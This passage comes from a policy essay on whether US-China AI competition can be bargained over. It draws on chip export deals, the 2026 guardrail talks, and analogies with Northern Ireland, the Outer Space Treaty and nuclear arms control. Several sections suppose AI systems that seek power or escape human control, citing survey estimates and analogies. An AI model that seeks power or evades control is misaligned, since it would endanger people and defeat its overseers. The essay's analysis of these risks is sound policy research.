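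The administration also had reasons other than money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 sales were part of a trade deal involving rare-earth magnets. China makes most of the world's supply, and American carmakers and arms manufacturers had run short. This was a side payment, in which the United States gave up a little AI capability for goods it needed more urgently. If American leaders had regarded AI capability as indivisible, they shouldn't have been willing to trade any of it for magnets.

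But Lutnick also had an argument that a firm believer in the race could accept. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argues that export controls deprive American firms of a huge market and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If they are right, selling older chips could increase America's chance of winning, and the arithmetic above no longer applies. Trump sold the second-best chip and kept the best, which fits this view. The H200 decision is therefore weak evidence about what he believed, and the exchange for magnets is somewhat better evidence.

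China's response is just as hard to interpret. Reportedly, no H200s had reached China when CSIS wrote its analysis, months after Trump's decision. In November 2026, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he guessed were many years behind. A government expecting a decisive finish within a few years should have bought every good chip on offer. China's restraint suggests that its leaders expect a longer contest, or worry more about depending on a rival than about falling behind for a while.

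They also had good reason to doubt that the offer would last. Washington had already allowed sales of the H20 and then blocked them once. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China may have wanted the chips but not trusted Washington to keep selling them, which is a commitment problem rather than a refusal to share.

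Chinese buyers may also have had other sources of chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, alleges that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Huang told Congress that Nvidia broke no trade laws. If the allegation is even partly true, some customers had little need for a licence to buy a second-best chip.

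The Trump administration has made more grand claims in public about dominance than Biden's officials did, yet it has offered China better chips than they would have. If rhetoric alone determined policy, we would expect the opposite.

### Why the talks stayed narrow

Trump may simply be talking to Americans when he promises to win. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public. Bessent is also comfortable combining talk of guardrails with talk of winning. In a November interview, he said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and urged American labs to keep their lead.

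But if race talk committed Trump to nothing, he would have no need to keep the guardrail talks quiet. Goddard's theory suggests that a leader constrained by his own promises might avoid putting a deal in writing, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" without publishing any. The White House also released its list of September's results late on a Friday night, when Washington officials traditionally release news they want overlooked. The timing may mean little, since Xi's visit ended that day and the White House had other results it was happy to advertise. The lack of published guardrails could also mean that officials hadn't yet worked out the details.

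The rhetoric might instead rule out deals over who leads but permit almost everything else. The published results fit this well, since they cover accidents, testing and military use but do not limit how capable AI may become. But Powell's theory would predict much the same pattern, because installing a telephone line is far easier than checking whether a rival is secretly training a stronger model. Governments that did not see AI as a race might therefore start with the telephone line too.

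Trump's explanation in September helps somewhat in choosing between these accounts. He was reportedly reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Had he said that China would cheat, Powell's account would look stronger. One remark can't settle the matter, and his stated reason may not be his real one, but it suggests that wanting to stay ahead limited what he would sign.

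Thorbecke calls the understanding on military AI "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between two technological superpowers. In Fearon's model, bargaining means that each side accepts less than the whole prize. By that standard, the summits of 2026 have involved very little bargaining over AI, and the best example is an exchange of chips for magnets in a trade deal. Trade may remain the easiest area for such exchanges. Bessent handles both tariffs and AI, and the September talks covered both, so either government could offer a concession on one in return for a concession on the other. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

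There is some direct evidence that race talk has made cooperation harder in China. One complaint at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 was that the AI Action Plan had undercut Chinese supporters of guardrails. A year later, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, citing the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. If each side treats a request for talks as an admission of weakness, neither will want to make one.

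Such rhetoric doesn't seem to have stopped Beijing from joining the talks. It may even have made the talks easier to defend at home, because each government could claim to be negotiating from strength. Bessent said in May that an agreement on AI safety was possible only because America was ahead, while Chinese commentators could tell their readers that America was asking for talks because it was falling behind.

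The Action Plan also did not silence the advocates of guardrails in China for long. In September 2026 Beijing released a new version of its AI safety framework that explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese companies had rarely published safety reports. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that only 3.6 per cent came with one. But in the autumn of 2026, Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that included tests by outsiders. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, deliberately weakened its newest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

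These companies gave up secrecy and some capability without a treaty, which is more than either government has clearly done in the talks. They may have acted for domestic reasons, since Chinese officials are preparing new AI laws and the Communist Party has its own reasons to want machines it can control. But if China's leaders believe they could lose control of AI, they have a reason to limit the race even if they expect to win it. They haven't made that case in public, and according to Thorbecke, Chinese officials still dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. Their speeches may therefore be as poor a guide as Trump's to what their government would sign.

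## Have stakes once described as all or nothing been bargained over later?

Northern Ireland, outer space and the atomic bomb all became subjects of negotiation after politicians had described them in terms that left little to negotiate. If the descriptions changed before the facts did, talking about AI differently might make a deal possible. But if the facts changed first, the new descriptions may only have reflected them.

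### Northern Ireland and Jerusalem

Goddard argues that Ulster and Jerusalem became indivisible through similar political processes but later had different outcomes. By the time her book appeared in 2009, the 1998 peace agreement seemed to be leading Northern Ireland to permanent peace. In Israel and the Palestinian territories, violence since the failure of peace talks in 2000 had killed 1,129 Israelis and 4,406 Palestinians. Her theory suggests that a territory becomes divisible again when leaders justify their claims with reasons that people in the other coalition can also accept.

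In 1912, unionists and nationalists argued over whose majority counted. The Downing Street Declaration, issued by the British and Irish governments in 1993, in effect counted both. It accepted the nationalist claim that the people of Ireland as a whole had a right to self-determination, but they could exercise it only if a majority in Northern Ireland consented, as unionists had always insisted. The Pensive Quill's *Beguiling Constitutional Narratives* (2025) quotes the political scientist John Coakley, who describes the crucial change as one of "counting rules". The article also criticises the principle of consent as the old unionist veto under another name. That is fair in practice, since unionists kept the decision for as long as they had a majority in the north. But republicans could now accept the veto without admitting that their own claim had been wrong.

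This wording took seven years to prepare. McBride's *Making of the Joint Declaration* traces it to 1986, when a priest, Alec Reid, approached the Irish politician Charles Haughey. Talks followed between John Hume, who led the moderate nationalists, and Gerry Adams of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Hume could speak to republicans and was welcome in London and Dublin. *John Hume*, an essay otherwise critical of him, credits the four men with finding a way for the IRA to lay down its arms without seeming defeated. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994.

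Under the 1998 agreement, the two sides shared a great deal without moving the border. Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted to join the Republic. Its people could call themselves British, Irish or both, and hold either passport. Ministers from north and south would meet in a joint council, and unionists and nationalists would govern Northern Ireland together.

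O'Leary, in *The Nature of the British-Irish Agreement*, explains how the original rules tied the two communities' leaders to each other. The Assembly elected a First Minister and a Deputy First Minister as a pair, who needed a majority of all members and the support of half the unionists and half the nationalists. In the first Assembly, unionists held 58 of the 108 seats and nationalists 42. The unionists could outvote everyone else, but they couldn't elect a First Minister without at least 21 nationalists. Nationalists couldn't bring down that First Minister without bringing down their own deputy too. Like the deposits in Fearon's game, these rules helped hold both sides to the deal.

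Sovereignty remained whole, because Northern Ireland still belonged to one state at a time. The parties agreed on a procedure for deciding which one, much as Powell would recommend. A future referendum resembles his lottery in that both sides accept it without knowing who will win. Few voters would have accepted a coin toss for Northern Ireland, but both sides already considered a vote legitimate. The agreement won the approval of 71 per cent of those who voted in Northern Ireland and 94 per cent in the Republic.

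Most of the wording had been available 25 years earlier, however, so good wording was not enough. According to the Dublin Review of Books, a British White Paper of March 1973 contained power-sharing, a partnership between north and south, another between Britain and Ireland, and a bill of rights. It led to a power-sharing government that took office in January 1974 and fell that May after a strike by unionist workers. Seamus Mallon, Hume's deputy, later called the 1998 agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners", after the place where politicians had negotiated the earlier arrangement.

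So something besides the formula must have changed, and one possibility is the state of the war. By the late 1980s, neither the British army nor the IRA had much prospect of winning outright. A stalemate gives both sides a reason to stop fighting, but this one had already lasted for years, and the IRA still needed an explanation for its supporters. The stalemate and the formula probably depended on each other, because the IRA wouldn't have wanted the formula if it had been close to victory, or been offered it if it had been beaten.

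European integration explains the timing less well. Britain and Ireland had both been in the European Community since January 1973, but the power-sharing government still collapsed in 1974. The single market did remove customs checks at the Irish border in 1993, which made the border matter less in daily life. An outside mediator, the former American senator George Mitchell, later chaired the talks that produced the 1998 agreement. He probably helped to finish them, but the two governments had agreed on the main formula before he arrived.

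Britain's attitude may have mattered as much as any of these, because a territory is easier to share when the state that holds it doesn't much mind losing it. From 1990, British ministers said publicly that Britain had no selfish strategic or economic interest in Northern Ireland.

Israel's governments have treated Jerusalem as indivisible, although the city can be physically divided and was from 1948 to 1967, as Elden notes in *Thinking Territory Politically*. Goddard's *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* describes how, after Israel captured the eastern part in 1967, Labor leaders offered Jews incentives to settle in certain areas, particularly the Old City. Under Likud, the main party of the right, settlement spread to traditionally Arab districts. In 1980 a Basic Law declared Jerusalem, "complete and united", the capital of Israel. Laws and settlement like these can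 make a position that began as rhetoric much harder to reverse. A politician who wanted to divide the city now had to deal with the Basic Law and the people living in the new housing, as well as old speeches.

Jerusalem also counts against some of the simpler explanations for peace in Ireland. The Camp David talks in 2000 failed even though President Clinton mediated personally and negotiators tried dividing sovereignty into parts. Such a division is of little use if one side keeps the parts that matter. Elden points out that a map of the proposed Palestinian state made it look like a simple landmass, when the plan included areas of shared control and restrictions on Palestinian sovereignty everywhere. He adds that even Israeli negotiators have said the Palestinians were right to refuse.

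### "Control of space"

In January 1958, Lyndon Johnson, then the leader of the Senate's Democrats, told his party's senators that control of space meant control of the world, a claim that sounds much like Putin's about AI. He imagined the masters of space causing droughts and floods. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, three months earlier, and the United States had yet to launch one.

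Johnson's staff had seen the political value of the subject from the start. George Reedy, a senior adviser, wrote to him in a long memo that "the race for control of the universe has started", as The Space Review recounts. Reedy later credited the idea to Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide. In NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), Reedy recalled Brewton telling him that the issue could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. He also recalled that hearing the January speech, which another aide had written, was like listening to an Old Testament prophet.

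A week after that speech, Johnson called in one address for more weapons and for the United Nations to control space. The LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025) also records him welcoming a student exchange with the Soviet Union at the end of January as a first step towards conquering space together. That November, at the White House's request, he went to the United Nations to support a new committee on the peaceful uses of space. He did not have to retract his description of the prize as total, because he had proposed sharing it almost at once.

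His audience may have left him room to do this. One survey from the time found that 54 per cent of Americans had never heard of Earth satellites, according to *Star of Hope*, a chapter of Stephen Buono's history of American space diplomacy, *The Province of All Mankind* (2025). Others wrote to the White House asking for a satellite dedicated to peace. Military leaders were less flexible. In *Space Control and National Security*, White, the head of the Air Force, insisted that the United States must win and keep "the capability to control space".

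President Kennedy also presented space as both a race to win and an area for cooperation. In a 1962 speech reproduced by Bunk, a history website, he vowed that space would not be filled with weapons of mass destruction and said of the United States, "we intend to be first". In September 1963 he asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition, and suggested a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not publicly accept the offer, and Kennedy died two months after making it. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent.

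The Moon landing, which Kennedy had publicly promised to win, was the part of the contest that remained a race, as Goddard's theory would lead us to expect. But only one country could be first, regardless of what anyone said in speeches. The Space Review's *Apollo and America’s Cold War (part 2)* describes how Johnson, as president, valued the landing for what it would do for America's image. Such prestige is hard to share, but a country can survive losing it.

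The two governments did bargain over much of the rest. Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, three months after a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon. American officials wanted rules in place before anyone could land there and claim territory. According to *A Celestial Magna Carta*, another chapter of Buono's book, the American and Soviet drafts agreed on about 80 per cent of the contents, partly because the negotiators copied passages from earlier UN resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty.

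Two disputes held up the talks on the Outer Space Treaty. The United States wanted full access at all times to other countries' bases on the Moon, while the Soviet Union wanted visits to be reciprocal. The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting a tracking station for one signatory open its territory to all of them. The Americans accepted reciprocal visits with reasonable notice, and the Soviets dropped their demand about tracking stations. Diplomats signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0.

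| What the treaty settled | What it left open |
|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction stationed in space | Conventional weapons in orbit, and missiles that pass through space |
| No national claims to the Moon or planets | Who would land first |
| No military bases or weapons tests on the Moon or planets | Spy satellites and other military uses of Earth orbit |

Critics said at the time that the two countries had given up only things neither wanted. Launching a bomb from orbit was less accurate and more expensive than firing it from the ground or a submarine. The historian Walter McDougall, whom Buono quotes, called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. Two days before the signing, the Soviets successfully tested a missile that could travel part way round the Earth in orbit before releasing its warhead. American officials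 decided the test didn't break the treaty because the missile never completed an orbit.

The critics are largely right about the weapons, but their point also explains how a stake could stop seeming all or nothing. Johnson's claim was a forecast, and ten years of satellites had shown that being in space did not give anyone control of the Earth. No one had to persuade the Air Force to give up its ambitions first. The ban on national claims is a better example of restraint, because in 1966 either country might still have reached the Moon first. Each gave up the chance to claim territory there in return for protection against the other's claim.

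The treaty's verification was weak, and nobody had the right to inspect a satellite in orbit. Cyrus Vance, a senior Pentagon official, admitted to senators that the Soviets could put a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit without America knowing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. A government can tolerate imperfect inspection if undetected cheating would gain its rival very little.

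### From the winning weapon to the arms treaties

A country that cheated on an agreement to control the atomic bomb could have gained a great deal. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. He said no country would give up its "winning weapons" for words alone.

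The bomb's apparent power helped make this offer thinkable. RAND's *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (1957) describes it as part of an unprecedented political response to just two bombs dropped on Japan. A work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), calls the years after the war a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly to avoid an arms race. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, describing a technology as decisive can sometimes make people more willing to share control of it.

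The plan failed anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe blame rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, find that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. Baruch wanted the controls in place before the United States gave up its bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Whoever went first would have had to trust the other side to follow, and friendlier language would not have removed that commitment problem.

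The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, which ended the American monopoly but did not bring a treaty. When talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958, Soviet negotiators publicly insisted that they would never accept less than a total ban. They held to this for five years, then accepted Kennedy's proposal for a limited ban. The New York Review of Books attributes the change to the same strain on Soviet resources that had led Moscow to put missiles in Cuba. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which both sides could check, but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect from abroad.

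In 1968 the two superpowers agreed with many other countries on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, because both then had an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. The states that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the others promised not to acquire them in return for a promise of disarmament negotiations and, as a side payment, access to civilian nuclear technology.

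In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements to limit their forces. One allowed each country only two sites for missile defences. The other froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Neither agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries kept adding warheads.

Aschenbrenner points out that cheating matters much less under a limit on large arsenals than under a complete ban. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one secretly builds 20 more, it gains a 2 per cent advantage. If both have promised to have none, the same 20 missiles give the cheating country a monopoly.

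Inspection had improved as well. The 1972 agreements relied on each side watching the other from satellites, which the Outer Space Treaty had not banned. Such information could also correct exaggerated fears. Reedy remembered a hearing in the 1950s that left senators thinking the Soviets had perhaps 1,500 missiles to America's 30. Analysts had wrongly assumed the Soviets were building as many missiles as they could.

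The facts changed first in this case, since the nuclear monopoly ended long before the arms treaties. But equal strength didn't force governments to make treaties, and they could have kept building defences instead. To sign the 1972 treaty on missile defence, American and Soviet leaders had to accept that neither country would be able to protect itself from the other, which is a very different view of the bomb from calling it a winning weapon.

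### What the settlements have in common

In all three cases the parties divided up the stake and left the hardest part for later or for open competition.

| Stake | What the parties shared or limited | What they left unsettled | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Government, citizenship, cross-border bodies | Which state it should finally belong to | Words in 1973, then the course of the war, then better words in 1993 |
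| Outer space | Territory on the Moon, nuclear weapons in orbit | The first landing, other military uses | Proposals to share came early, but evidence made them cheaper |
| Atomic bomb | Testing, spread to new states, launchers, defences | The number of warheads | The end of the American monopoly |

Rough equality between the sides also seems to have helped bargaining. Neither army could win in Northern Ireland, either superpower might have reached the Moon first, and by 1972 each could destroy the other. The sides were unequal in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and in Jerusalem, all of which Israel has controlled since 1967. By this measure, an American lead of several months in AI models looks more like the late 1960s than 1946, though the much larger gap in chips weakens the comparison.

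The other conditions are less consistent. Governments could verify the 1972 limits well, but they had little ability to check the ban on weapons in orbit. In Northern Ireland, an international commission confirmed in 2005, seven years after the agreement, that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use. Good verification seems necessary mainly where secret cheating would be dangerous. Hume's ability to speak to both coalitions was important in Ireland, but no Cold War politician had a following in both Washington and Moscow. Cold War leaders only had to justify each deal to their own side, and no US senator voted against the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

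These cases can refute the idea that all-or-nothing language always rules out a later bargain, because one exception is enough. They provide almost no evidence of how often such bargains happen. Whether negotiation settles one in ten of these stakes or nine in ten, someone who picked three famous settlements would find three successes out of three. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list every stake that leaders had once called all or nothing, including forgotten ones and those that ended in conquest, and trace how each one ended.

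The three cases are not really independent either. The same two governments negotiated over space and nuclear weapons in the same years, and officials hoped that success with one treaty would help with the next. The conditions these settlements share might also be present in failed ones. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government of 1974 divided the stake much as the 1998 agreement did, and it lasted less than five months.

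These bargains took a long time to reach, which is another reason for caution about AI. Nine years passed between Johnson's speech and the Outer Space Treaty, 26 between Baruch's plan and the limits of 1972, and 86 between the first proposal to exclude part of Ulster and the 1998 agreement. While Cold War diplomats negotiated, neither superpower gained an advantage that let it disarm the other. If AI improved as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, negotiators might have only a few years before one side gained such an advantage.

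## Could describing AI differently make bargaining possible again?

Reframing means replacing one public description of a stake with another that allows different settlements. Writers have compared AI to electricity, a danger that no state can control, a Trojan horse and a competition that never ends. A new description would have to give Washington and Beijing each a way to defend a deal to its own supporters, as the 1993 declaration did for unionists and nationalists. It won't help much if it leaves control over rivals as hard to share as before, or if only one government will repeat it.

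### A technology like electricity

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has uses throughout the economy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay by the economist Diane Coyle, classes AI as general-purpose, along with electricity and telecommunications. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, because people first had to find good uses for it, such as the washing machine. If AI works the same way, a country can prosper with models that others built, and its gains don't make anyone else worse off.

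Coyle suspects that people see a contest between nations partly because they are watching the leading American and Chinese AI firms fight for market share, which one firm can gain only if another loses it. She thinks it is tempting but misleading to see the two countries the same way.

Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, makes a military version of this argument. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", not an arms race, and that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. That share may understate what cheap software can do. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports a test in which 20 people using the Maven system chose targets as efficiently as a 2,000-person team had in the 2003 Iraq war. But the test also supports Scharre's point about adoption, since the army gained by reorganising its work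 around the software.

China's government already holds a view close to this description. Turobov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) says Washington judges AI leadership by computing power, market value and the test scores of the best models, while Beijing looks at how widely a country uses AI in its industries and public services. Smaller countries have reason to like the description too. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the best are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. It still calls deployment a race, but many countries could do well in it.

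Späth agrees that most states can get all the AI they need without building the best models. But he thinks that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them leads the world. This is hard to reconcile with his own observation that openly published models keep catching up with the leaders within months. But he calls that pattern an equaliser only "for now", because the leading firms are trying to stop others from copying them.

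Comparing AI to electricity makes its benefits seem easier to divide, but dividing them was never the main obstacle to a bargain. Even Aschenbrenner would share them with a defeated China. The comparison doesn't address the fear that the country leading in AI might disarm all the others, because nobody expected that of the first country with power stations.

### A danger that neither side may be able to control

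Rendall and colleagues want the two governments to treat loss of control over AI as a common threat. If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one cannot give either government supremacy, which is the hardest thing for them to share. Both could then gain by limiting AI capability before anyone builds one.

Knowledge about safety is also easier to share than most military knowledge. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so an American laboratory that finds a way to prevent this has good reason to tell Chinese laboratories. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz reviews, suggests that rivals must already trust each other more to share more complex safety technologies, because they have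 to work together closely and risk exposing secrets.

Martha Lane Fox, a British technology entrepreneur, offers aviation as a model for AI, according to Computer Weekly. She credits aviation's safety record to decades of shared vigilance and learning. Airlines have kept competing throughout, so rivals can work together on a common danger and remain rivals.

Some people in the industry use the strongest form of this description. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Governments are more guarded, and they don't all mean the same thing by danger. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that China treats AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development. American and Chinese officials could both promise to keep AI under human control while worrying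 about different events. That might make it easier for them to write a joint statement but harder to agree on a list of forbidden systems.

Fearon also questions how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something hard to imagine isn't necessarily unlikely, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. In a 2023 survey they cite, a large minority of AI researchers (40 per cent) saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

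### A prize the winner may regret

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but any who came for a prize are making a mistake. Similarly, the fact that companies and governments are racing to build AI doesn't prove that racing is good for them.

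Grace's main image is of several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get such a prize. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to pull the biggest horse into your own town square. Grace directs the argument at people who say coordination is hopeless because the other side is bound to race. They have shown that the other side is racing, but not that it would continue if it understood the risk.

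A belief like this could change the outcome of the race game from the discussion of self-fulfilling prophecies. In that game, each state gets 10 if both hold back, and a state that believes in permanent dominance values racing alone at 15. If the racer also has a chance r of losing control of its AI, a disaster scored at −100, racing alone is worth 15(1 − r) − 100r, which falls below 10 once r is more than about 4.3 per cent. At 5 per cent it is worth 9.25, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, even if it still believes that winning would bring permanent dominance.

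The situation is different if the rival is racing anyway. Soldiers in a wooden horse attack the city that let them in, but an AI that escaped in one country could harm all of them, so a state that holds back is still at risk. If the risk is 5 per cent, holding back alone has an expected payoff of 1 × 0.95 − 100 × 0.05 = −4.05. Joining the race at the same risk has a better one, 4 × 0.95 − 100 × 0.05 = −1.2. Joining becomes the worse choice only if it raises the risk above about 7.7 per cent. It might well do so, since a close race leaves less time for safety, but a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could believe that joining would lower the risk.

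No government has adopted Grace's description. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has taken almost the reverse position, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson report. He wants to move fast even though AI might not do what people intend, which is what he means by imperfect alignment.

### A competition without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no point at which someone has won, partly because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. If leads usually shrink this fast, rivals could agree to limit capabilities in small, reciprocal steps without either one falling permanently behind. Arbel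 and Tokson think dropping the race metaphor would make it possible to consider a measured pace of development and agreements on military AI.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips. These technologies depend on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. AI that quickly improved itself might also turn a small lead into a lasting one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but that is also a forecast, and their description of AI fails if the forecast is wrong.

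Describing AI competition as a contest with no finish line removes a reason to think that a deal is impossible, but it doesn't give anyone much reason to want one. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and still wants America to be 12 to 24 months ahead. An endless contest isn't necessarily safe, either. The nuclear arms race had no finish line, and the superpowers kept it up for decades.

Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, has made the best-known case of 2026 against describing AI competition as an arms race. She leads the Cambridge project behind *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, she thinks that competition between nations is inevitable but that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries like Britain. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that when leaders believe in a finish line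 nobody can locate, their only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up." She would rather they thought of the space race, which led to a treaty.

*This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), a WIRED interview, gives the former executive's view of where the arms-race idea came from. She thinks some people sincerely believed that AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so democracies should "hold the keys", while others opposed regulation and found China a convenient bogeyman. In her account, ChatGPT then drew attention to AI during a pandemic and a war in Ukraine, when people were already thinking about borders and weapons.

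Harding wants middle powers such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain to form a coalition so that they don't have to side with a superpower. Turobov, her colleague, thinks the foundations for wider cooperation exist. He and others analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the G20, NATO, the African Union and the South-East Asian group ASEAN. They found that the bodies had similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and help for workers, but would pursue them in different ways. The researchers had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines.

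This is good evidence that many governments can discuss AI without calling it a race. But most of those governments had no chance of winning one, and the priorities they share don't limit how powerful anyone's AI may become. A middle-power coalition could host talks or withhold parts that the superpowers need, but it couldn't make Washington and Beijing trust each other. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister who contributed to the same anthology, warns that middle powers can also lose influence if they are complacent about new technology.

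### Beijing's language of cooperation

China already describes AI in the way that many of these critics recommend. It has a Global AI Governance Initiative, which ASEAN has engaged with but not adopted, and it promotes openly published AI models as inclusive and cooperative. Scott points out that these models also serve China's strategic interests by helping it shape technical standards and rely less on American technology. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, thinks the American and Chinese governments have both chosen technological nationalism over cooperation on safety.

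China's offer can be genuine even if it is self-interested, and it has more substance than Putin's 2017 promise. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, anyone can copy it, including American companies, so the company has shared some capability. But China could stop publishing once its models took the lead, and nobody can yet tell whether it would.

Even if Beijing's language is sincere, American politicians may be unable to use it because their opponents associate it with China. A president who repeated it would invite the kind of attack that Senator Sanders faced. A description from a middle power, or from American generals, might be easier for a president to use.

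| Description | What it could make easier to share | Which governments use it? | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like electricity | Benefits | China in its plans, and many middle powers | It leaves out military domination |
| A shared danger | Safety knowledge, and limits on capability | Both superpowers, in general terms | It can become a reason to get there first |
| A prize the winner may regret | Control, by making it less attractive | None | It depends on how bad losing to the rival seems |
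| No finish line | Capability, in small steps | Few explicitly, though international bodies often avoid race talk | It fails if a short lead can become permanent |

### Why the bomb never became a common enemy

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) examines why attempts to unite the world against nuclear weapons failed. Macrosecuritisation means persuading states to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures. Lock-in means that a technology becomes hard to give up. Rendall summarises the study in a forum post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, and thinks its lessons may apply to AI.

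When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. But President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built armed forces and alliances around the bomb, so getting rid of it had become difficult and expensive. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people agree that it needs controlling.

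Nuclear weapons also seemed to make major wars rarer, but they would make a war far worse if deterrence ever failed. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year, a leader who serves for four years faces a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over a century is about 63 per cent. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones. Rendall doesn't think voters make this calculation deliberately. In surveys, many Americans and Russians said a nuclear war might well kill them, but few listed it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they felt they could do nothing about it.

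The parallel with AI is close in some ways. Experts disagree about the danger, and armies and companies are already reorganising themselves around the technology. An army that depends on a system like Maven won't easily give it up. Späth reports that Maven helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

Rendall also quotes an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark, and each rung brings five times as much money. If anyone reaches the top, the ladder explodes and kills everybody. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so one more step always looks like a reasonable bet.

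AI might still differ from the bomb by giving leaders a selfish reason to care about the risk, one that Cold War leaders mostly lacked. If superintelligence could arrive within a decade, as many now expect, the leaders who take the risk may live to see the result. Rendall is less hopeful, because making AI safe may be a long and messy process in which no single year looks especially dangerous.

His history doesn't show that bargaining is hopeless without a common enemy. The superpowers agreed to limit nuclear tests, launchers and missile defences while still threatening each other with nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, sees a more ambitious "common security" arrangement among the great powers as one way out of the nuclear danger. A narrow agreement on AI would probably require much less of Washington and Beijing. The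 surveys also suggest that a warning works better when it includes a specific action to take.

### When danger becomes a reason to hurry

A government that believes AI is supremely dangerous may decide it has to be the first to build it. Harding's account suggests this has already happened, since some who wanted democracies to control AI were sincerely worried about safety. Aschenbrenner wants America to race partly so that it can use some of its lead to make superintelligence safe.

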